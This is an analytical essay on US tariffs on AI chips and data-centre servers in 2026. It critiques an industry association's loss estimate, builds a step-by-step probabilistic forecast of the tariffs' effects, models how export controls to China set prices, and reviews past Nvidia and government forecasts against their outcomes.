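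Trump's order called this tariff Phase 1 and asked the Commerce Department to report on data-centre chips by July 1. The department had not published the report by late August. Politico then reported that officials were considering a second phase covering laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, January's exemptions might not carry over, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to let each company import chips duty-free up to the volume it had promised to make in the United States. In September, Lutnick said companies producing in the country would not pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The administration had announced no second phase by early December.

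| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Servers for large US data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on advanced chips, Section 232 | In force since January | Exempt |
| Wider chip tariff, Section 232 | Under consideration | Could lose the exemption |
| "Excess capacity" tariffs on 14 economies, Section 301 | Proposed on November 25 | Exempt in the draft for Taiwan |
| Extra tariff on Chinese chips, Section 301 | 0% until June 23, 2027, then a rate not yet set | Affects only Chinese chips |

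The draft tariff on Taiwan is 15 percent, or up to 25 percent under a fallback plan. Luo Minting's report for the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026) lists servers, circuit boards, network switches and chips among the exclusions. Power supplies, batteries and fans shipped separately are exempt only if used in civil aircraft. A complete server rack from Taiwan would therefore enter free of the tariff, while a factory in Texas would pay it on the fans and power supplies it imports to build the same rack. Companies have until January 5, 2027 to comment, and hearings start on January 25. USTR proposed no new tariff on Mexico (Stevenson, 2026, *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs*).

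### The industry association's estimate

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, published the most prominent forecast. In *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (October 23, 2026), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would cost the United States about $180 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, or 0.56 percent of GDP, and endanger 474,000 jobs.

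The method comes from CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published in June. Wagener first calculates how much the tariff would add to the cost of a data centre:

effective tax = share spent on computing equipment × share imported × tariff rate

Multiplying 78 percent, 80 percent and 25 percent gives an effective tax of 15.6 percent. The 80 percent is the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70 to 90 percent. Wagener assumes that buyers pay nearly the whole tariff because they have few other suppliers.

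He then assumes how much construction each type of builder would cancel, delay beyond the period or move abroad.

| Builder | Share of spending | Assumed loss | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Developers and AI cloud firms that borrow | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| All | 100% | | 20 points |

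The June estimate was a loss of $450 billion, or $90 billion a year, which was a fifth of the $2.25 trillion in planned spending. The October figure is twice as large because planned spending had grown, while the effective tax is unchanged. If Wagener still assumed a loss of a fifth, the $900 billion now at risk implies planned spending of about $4.5 trillion. That would require roughly $560 billion of imported equipment a year, about twice the rate of processing unit imports in early 2026. This is possible, given how fast imports have grown, but the $900 billion figure depends on it.

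The loss rates are judgments, and the 40 percent rate for borrowers matters most. Wagener chose it because a 15.6 percent cost increase would use up nearly all the return that shareholders in such projects expect, which is 11 to 19 percent a year. Whether that is right depends on how long the equipment lasts. A $100 million project that is 70 percent debt at 8 percent interest, and rents out its servers for $26.5 million a year for five years, would earn shareholders about 15 percent a year. If the project cost $115.6 million and the rent stayed the same, they would put in $34.7 million and get back only $31.1 million. If the project earned steady rent indefinitely, the same cost increase would lower their return only to about 10 percent.

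For servers that last five years, Wagener's argument holds as long as rents don't rise. But a tariff would raise costs for every American competitor, and computing capacity is scarce, so rents could rise. A 15.6 percent increase in rent would restore the old return. His estimate leaves out any such increase, along with any fall in chip sellers' prices.

Wagener's conversion of lost construction into lost GDP also tends towards a high estimate. He counts 65 cents of each lost dollar as American value added, then multiplies by 1.7 for knock-on spending. That gives about $1.10, which he rounds down to $1. The multiplier assumes that electricians and builders who lose this work wouldn't find other work. The 65 cents includes the profit that American designers make on chips built abroad, although Nvidia would still earn that profit if the data centre moved to Canada. The estimate also treats delayed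 data centres as cancelled.

CCIA stated its condition more clearly than the Consumer Technology Association did in 2019, and the June study included milder policies. A 10 percent tariff cut the estimated annual loss from $90 billion to $45 billion. Exempting servers cut it to $36 billion with a 25 percent tariff and to $16 billion with a 10 percent tariff. None of these versions exempts companies that invest in the United States, as the policy Lutnick has described would. The October title also includes Section 301 tariffs as a possible cause of the loss. A month later, USTR left servers out of its draft for Taiwan, which made a loss from those tariffs less likely.

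### Forecasting the price of one server

A hypothetical AI server, imported from Taiwan for a large American data centre, costs $400,000 at the border. The forecasts below estimate how much a wider chip tariff will add to its price by the end of 2027. Their probabilities and ranges are judgments based on the evidence given with each one.

The administration has usually carried out its recent plans for Section 232 tariffs. It put a 50 percent tariff on copper products in 2025 and a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells and chip wafers, from December 4, 2026, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*. But such plans can stall, like the car tariff that never took effect in 2019. A 60 percent chance of a wider chip tariff seems reasonable.

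Whether the tariff would cover data-centre servers is less certain. Politico's sources thought it might, but officials exempted servers in January and again in the November draft. Multiplying a 60 percent chance that it would cover them by the 60 percent chance of the tariff itself gives a combined chance of 36 percent, with a plausible range of 15 to 60 percent.

The applied tariff rate is harder to estimate than the chance that a tariff is imposed. Suppose Lutnick's plan lets a company import one chip duty-free for each chip it has promised to make in the United States. A company that needs 1,000 chips would then owe duty only on imports beyond the number it has promised to make.

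| Promised US output | Imports | Duty-free | Taxed at 25% | Average rate on imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 800 | 22% |
| 300 | 700 | 300 | 400 | 14% |
| 375 | 625 | 375 | 250 | 10% |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The example assumes that the company makes the chips it promised. If it gets the quota for a promise alone, it might import more and still pay little in tariffs. In early December Trump attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Arizona (White House, *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance*, 2026). TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the size of its quota alone could decide whether the tariff matters.

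*The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), forecasts that a tariff with exemptions for investors would add "minimal cost". Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have all promised American manufacturing. CCIA paid for both studies, but they reach very different results for the policy that officials have described. A range of 2 to 25 percent, with a central rate of 10 percent, covers both outcomes.

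The applied rate also depends on the price that customs taxes. By CCIA's figures, Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent, so a chip it sells for $100 costs it about $25. If Nvidia imported bare chips itself and could declare what it paid its suppliers, a 25 percent tariff on that chip would be about $6.25. The price of a server assembled abroad already includes Nvidia's full selling price for its chips, and servers made up about 72 percent of the value of accelerator imports in 2025, so most imports would not benefit from the lower declared price.

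### Who would pay for a scarce chip

Importers paid about 94 percent of the 2018–2019 tariffs on ordinary Chinese goods, which came mostly from factories with thin margins. A factory that earns $5 on a $100 device can't cut its price by $20 to offset a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia could sell a $100 chip for $80 and still make $55, so the older evidence is a weak guide to who would pay a tariff on its chips. Whether Nvidia would cut its price depends on how it sets prices during a shortage.

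Suppose suppliers can make only 100 chips because packaging plants and memory makers are at full capacity, and buyers want 130 at the current price. If a tariff lowers demand by 10 percent, buyers still want 117. Suppliers still sell all 100 and have no reason to cut their price, so importers pay the whole tariff.

The result reverses if the seller has already raised its price until buyers want exactly 100 chips. A US tariff then leaves some chips unsold at that price, and the seller has to lower it to sell them in America or elsewhere. If total output is fixed and buyers everywhere respond to price in the same way:

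importer's share of the tariff = share of chips sold outside the United States

If Americans buy 70 percent of the chips, they pay only 30 percent of the tariff, and the seller bears the rest. Evidence from 2025 suggests that Americans pay a larger share, since the prices of imported semiconductors rose along with the tariff. CCIA also says that suppliers can't keep up with demand for data-centre equipment. The forecast therefore assumes that Americans pay 95 percent of the tariff, with a range of 30 to 100 percent.

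If the 25 percent tariff applies to the hypothetical server, its border price rises by 0.25 × 0.95 × $400,000, or $95,000. The chance of this is about 14 percent, which is the 36 percent chance of the tariff times the 40 percent chance that no duty-free quota covers the server. The expected rise is therefore about $13,700. As with laptops in 2019, the actual result will be far from this average, because the server either enters duty-free or costs about $95,000 more.

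### From one server to a data centre

A tariff on servers raises the cost of a data centre only in proportion to the share of that cost that goes to imported equipment. CCIA puts this share at 62 percent (78 percent × 80 percent). The CSIS researchers count only the value of the chips, which they put at 54 cents of every dollar, and say that the United States imports 60 percent of its chips. Those figures give a share of 32 percent, so a 25 percent tariff would raise costs by 8 percent, about half of CCIA's result.

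The CSIS share is probably too low for this purpose because it assumes that 60 percent of chips are imported. That is an average for all chips, including those in cars and appliances, whereas nearly all AI servers are imported. The brief also applies the 60 percent inconsistently. It says that a 100 percent tariff on all chips would add $1.44 trillion to a $2.7 trillion building programme, but $1.44 trillion is the full value of the chips. With 60 percent imported, the increase would be about $0.87 trillion. A better central value for the share is 60 percent of data-centre costs, with a range of 32 to 74 percent. The top of the range combines CCIA's 78 percent with imports of 95 percent.

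CCIA's assumptions imply that data centre construction falls 1.3 percent for each 1 percent increase in cost (20 ÷ 15.6). ITIF uses the same ratio for purchases of computing and communications goods, taking it from a study by Cette and colleagues. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because a company racing to build AI often won't delay a data centre the way consumers can put off buying a laptop. ITIF also forecasts that a 25 percent tariff would cut purchases of computing and communications goods by 26 percent, or $12.5 billion. That implies a market of about $48 billion, but the United States imported processing units worth three times that much in half a year, so the forecast is hard to apply to servers.

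An April 2025 episode suggests that buyers respond less. Scott Bickley, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2025), expected tariffs to freeze data-centre projects in the short term and said costs could rise by up to 30 percent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued that the tariffs would leave America's cost position in AI infrastructure mostly unchanged, and that the larger danger was investors withdrawing their money. SemiAnalysis was closer to the outcome, as US computer imports grew 79 percent that year. However, officials exempted servers within days, so the year mainly tested the policy forecast and does not show how buyers would react to paying the tariff.

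Many projects are also late for reasons unrelated to tariffs. CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that nearly half of the American data centres planned for 2026 faced delays because of shortages. If a site is waiting for a transformer, a tariff on its servers may not add to the delay. A central response of 0.7, with a range of 0.2 to 1.5, allows for a mix of urgent and cost-sensitive buyers.

Switching suppliers would help importers less than it did under the China tariffs, because a Section 232 tariff can cover every country. Importers might save nothing by moving assembly from Taiwan to Mexico, which exported $82.9 billion of servers in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026). They would have to assemble servers in the United States instead. The Dallas Fed reports that leading Taiwanese manufacturers have announced their first American server plants, many of them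 in Texas. The forecast assumes that 10 percent of the taxed servers (range 0 to 30 percent) will move to American plants and escape the tariff by the end of 2027. It does not include the higher cost of assembling them there.

Multiplying the six steps gives an unconditional forecast:

expected fall in construction = chance × applied rate × importer's share × imported share × response × share not moved

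| Step | Central value | Range | Result if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tariff reaches these servers | 36% | 15% to 60% | 0.5% to 2.2% |
| Applied rate | 10% | 2% to 25% | 0.3% to 3.2% |
| Importer's share of the tariff | 95% | 30% to 100% | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| Imported equipment in data-centre cost | 60% | 32% to 74% | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Response of purchases | 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 0.4% to 2.8% |
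| Taxed servers not moved to US plants | 90% | 70% to 100% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| All six at their central values | | | 1.3% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the applied tariff rate. Varying that rate across its range changes the result twelvefold, compared with about sevenfold for how much purchases respond and fourfold for the probability that the tariff is imposed. A draft of the exemption rules would narrow the forecast much more than better research on pass-through would.

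CCIA's forecast of a 20 percent loss is about 15 times the central result. CCIA assumes that the tariff takes effect at 25 percent with no exemptions, which accounts for a factor of 7 (1 ÷ 0.36 × 2.5). Its assumptions about buyers and suppliers account for the remaining factor of about 2. Most of the gap therefore comes from comparing a conditional forecast with an unconditional one, as it did for laptops in 2019.

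The 1.3 percent average includes a 64 percent chance of no effect. If the tariff is imposed, the central estimate is a 3.6 percent fall, and combining the other five ranges gives roughly 0.3 to 12 percent, assuming their errors are independent. They may not be, because officials are more likely to tax servers if they also offer generous quotas. A high chance of a tariff therefore probably goes with a low applied rate, which would make the average smaller than 1.3 percent.

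Soon after a tariff starts, researchers can score only the first three steps of the forecast. Customs revenue divided by the value of server imports will give the applied rate, and contract prices for the same server model will show how much of the tariff the importer pays. Nobody will observe the data centres companies would have built without the tariff.

### Memory prices as a rival cause

Memory prices rose sharply while these forecasts were being published. AI servers need a lot of memory, and manufacturers shifted production towards the high-bandwidth memory used with accelerators, which left less ordinary memory for everything else. In early January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary working memory would rise 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter. A month later it raised the forecast to 90 to 95 percent, a revision of 35 percentage points,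 which was larger than the 25 percent tariff under discussion.

If the $400,000 server contains $40,000 of memory and storage and those prices double, the server costs $440,000 before any tariff. A 25 percent tariff that the importer pays in full then adds $110,000, for a total of $550,000. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the entire $150,000 increase to the tariff. The tariff would also be $10,000 higher than a forecast based on the old price, because it is a percentage of the server's price. Falling solar panel prices caused the opposite error in 2018.

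Average import values are an even worse guide to a tariff's effect on prices. CCIA reports that the average value of a processing unit from Mexico rose to about three and a half times its 2019 level by 2025. Through August 2026, the number of units fell 24 percent from a year earlier while their value more than doubled. CCIA uses these figures to argue that more expensive machines are driving the trade deficit with Mexico. A 25 percent tariff would be a small part of such an increase, most of which probably reflects more powerful servers and costlier parts, but a careless evaluator could attribute the increase to a tariff that began in the same year.

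Comparing operators on either side of the 100-megawatt threshold could isolate the tariff's effect, because they face the same memory prices but only the larger sites have the data-centre exemption. In the example, the price of an H200 server rises by $150,000 for a smaller operator that pays the tariff and by $40,000 for a larger one that does not. The difference gives the correct estimate of $110,000. Comparing price changes avoids mistaking large buyers' usual discounts for a tariff effect. The method would fail if sellers gave scarce servers to large customers first and charged smaller ones extra. There may also be too few taxed buyers, since research laboratories and startups have their own exemptions.

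If the US government extends its chip tariff to laptops in 2027, memory prices will still be changing, so forecasters will need a baseline that reflects those changes. Canadian laptop prices would be a better baseline than the previous year's US prices, because Canadian buyers also pay more for memory but don't pay the US tariff.

### Why export controls need a different model

A tariff sets a price difference and lets buyers choose the quantity. An export control sets a limit on quantity or quality and lets the price adjust. Pass-through is therefore no use for forecasting a control, because there is no tax to pass on. The question is how many chips still reach China, and how much buyers there will pay for them:

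price in China = old price × (old quantity ÷ new quantity)^(1 ÷ elasticity of demand)

The table uses the elasticity of 1.3 that ITIF uses for computing goods, since nobody has a good estimate for Chinese demand for accelerators.

| Chips available, compared with no controls | Price in China |
|---|---|
| 80% | +19% |
| 60% | +48% |
| 40% | +102% |
| 25% | +190% |

Under a tariff, the government collects the difference between the buyer's price and the seller's, but under an export control that difference goes to whoever gets hold of the chips, which gives smugglers a reason to supply more. Chinese chipmakers also gain customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The quantity available in China therefore depends on enforcement, Chinese production and how many chips companies design to fall just inside the legal limits.

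Prices reported from China in 2025 are in the range this model would produce. A July 2025 Financial Times investigation found server racks with Nvidia's banned B200 chips on sale at about 50 percent above the American price. Applied in reverse, the formula implies that at a 50 percent premium, buyers could still get about 60 percent of what they would otherwise have bought. That figure is rough, because a lower elasticity would imply more available chips, and because the supply includes Chinese-made chips and computing power rented abroad.

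The premium had been higher when the racks first appeared that May. Anyone forecasting prices from the legal supply alone, which was zero, would have predicted an enormous rise. Enforcement could still push the price up. Mack (2026) reports in *Trump talks export controls, Nvidia on historic trip to the Far East* that scrutiny of chip smuggling was mounting in November 2026, when Trump backed Nvidia's plan for a board committee on national security and export controls. If the available supply fell from 60 to 40 percent, the model's premium would double.

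The January 2026 tariff is partly an export measure. In December 2025 Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. Chips made in Taiwan can pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government collects that 25 percent through the tariff when they enter the US. A forecaster who treats the tariff only as a tax on American buyers would miss its effects in China.

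### Export-control forecasts and their outcomes

Nvidia has to tell investors how it expects new controls to affect its sales, so it has published some of the few forecasts that give both a number and a date. American officials have published others. These five forecasts cover periods that ended by January 2026.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| August 2022, Nvidia: new licence rules put about $400m of one quarter's China sales at risk | Sales of alternative products largely made up the loss |
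| November 2023, Nvidia: sales to China and other restricted countries, 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue, would fall sharply next quarter, and growth elsewhere would more than offset it | China fell to a mid-single-digit share, and data-centre revenue rose 27% |
| April 2025, Nvidia: up to $5.5bn in charges for H20 chips it could no longer sell to China | $4.5bn |
| June 2025, US Commerce Department: Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000 shipped in China, by the research firm IDC's count |
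| August 2025, Nvidia: $2bn to $5bn of H20 sales next quarter if geopolitical problems eased | About $50m |

Nvidia's 2022 figure was a warning about sales at risk, so it was not wrong even though Nvidia kept most of those sales. Nvidia kept them by designing the A800, a version of its main AI chip with slower connections between chips, which complied with the new rules. A model that treated the control as a fixed limit on quantity would have missed this. Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later, despite two rounds of controls.

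The November 2023 forecast was right about both the fall in sales to China and the growth elsewhere. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so chips that could no longer go to China went to other customers. Export controls therefore cost the seller much less in a shortage than in a normal market. The same shortage makes the effects of tariffs on servers hard to forecast.

The charge for unsold H20 chips was the easiest to forecast, because Nvidia knew its inventory and orders. The actual charge was still a fifth below the maximum Nvidia had stated, because the company found other uses for some of the materials.

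In its August 2025 forecast, Nvidia had to predict the policies of both the American and Chinese governments. Washington had said in July that it would allow H20 sales again, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips. Nvidia estimated that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s if those problems eased, and left that amount out of its main revenue forecast. An investor who added the midpoint to expected revenue would have been off by about $3.45 billion, almost all of it from mispredicting policy. Forecasters of American tariffs rarely face this problem, because foreign governments can't normally stop Americans from importing.

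The Huawei forecast came from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, who told Congress that the company's production capacity would be "at or below 200,000" chips. IDC counted 800,000, and no single cause explains a gap that large. Kessler was describing production capacity, while IDC counted shipments, which can include chips from stock. Huawei had earlier obtained many TSMC-made chips through an intermediary and could package them in 2025. Some of its products also combine two chips in one package, so the count depends on whether each package is treated as one chip or two.

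Kessler's figure may therefore have been a better estimate of what Chinese factories could make than of what Chinese companies could buy. A forecast of prices inside China depends on what the companies could buy. The two amounts will move closer together as Huawei uses up its TSMC-made chips, unless it finds another outside source. Extending the 2025 shipments in a straight line would then overestimate China's supply, while starting from Kessler's figure would require judging how fast Chinese factories are adding capacity.
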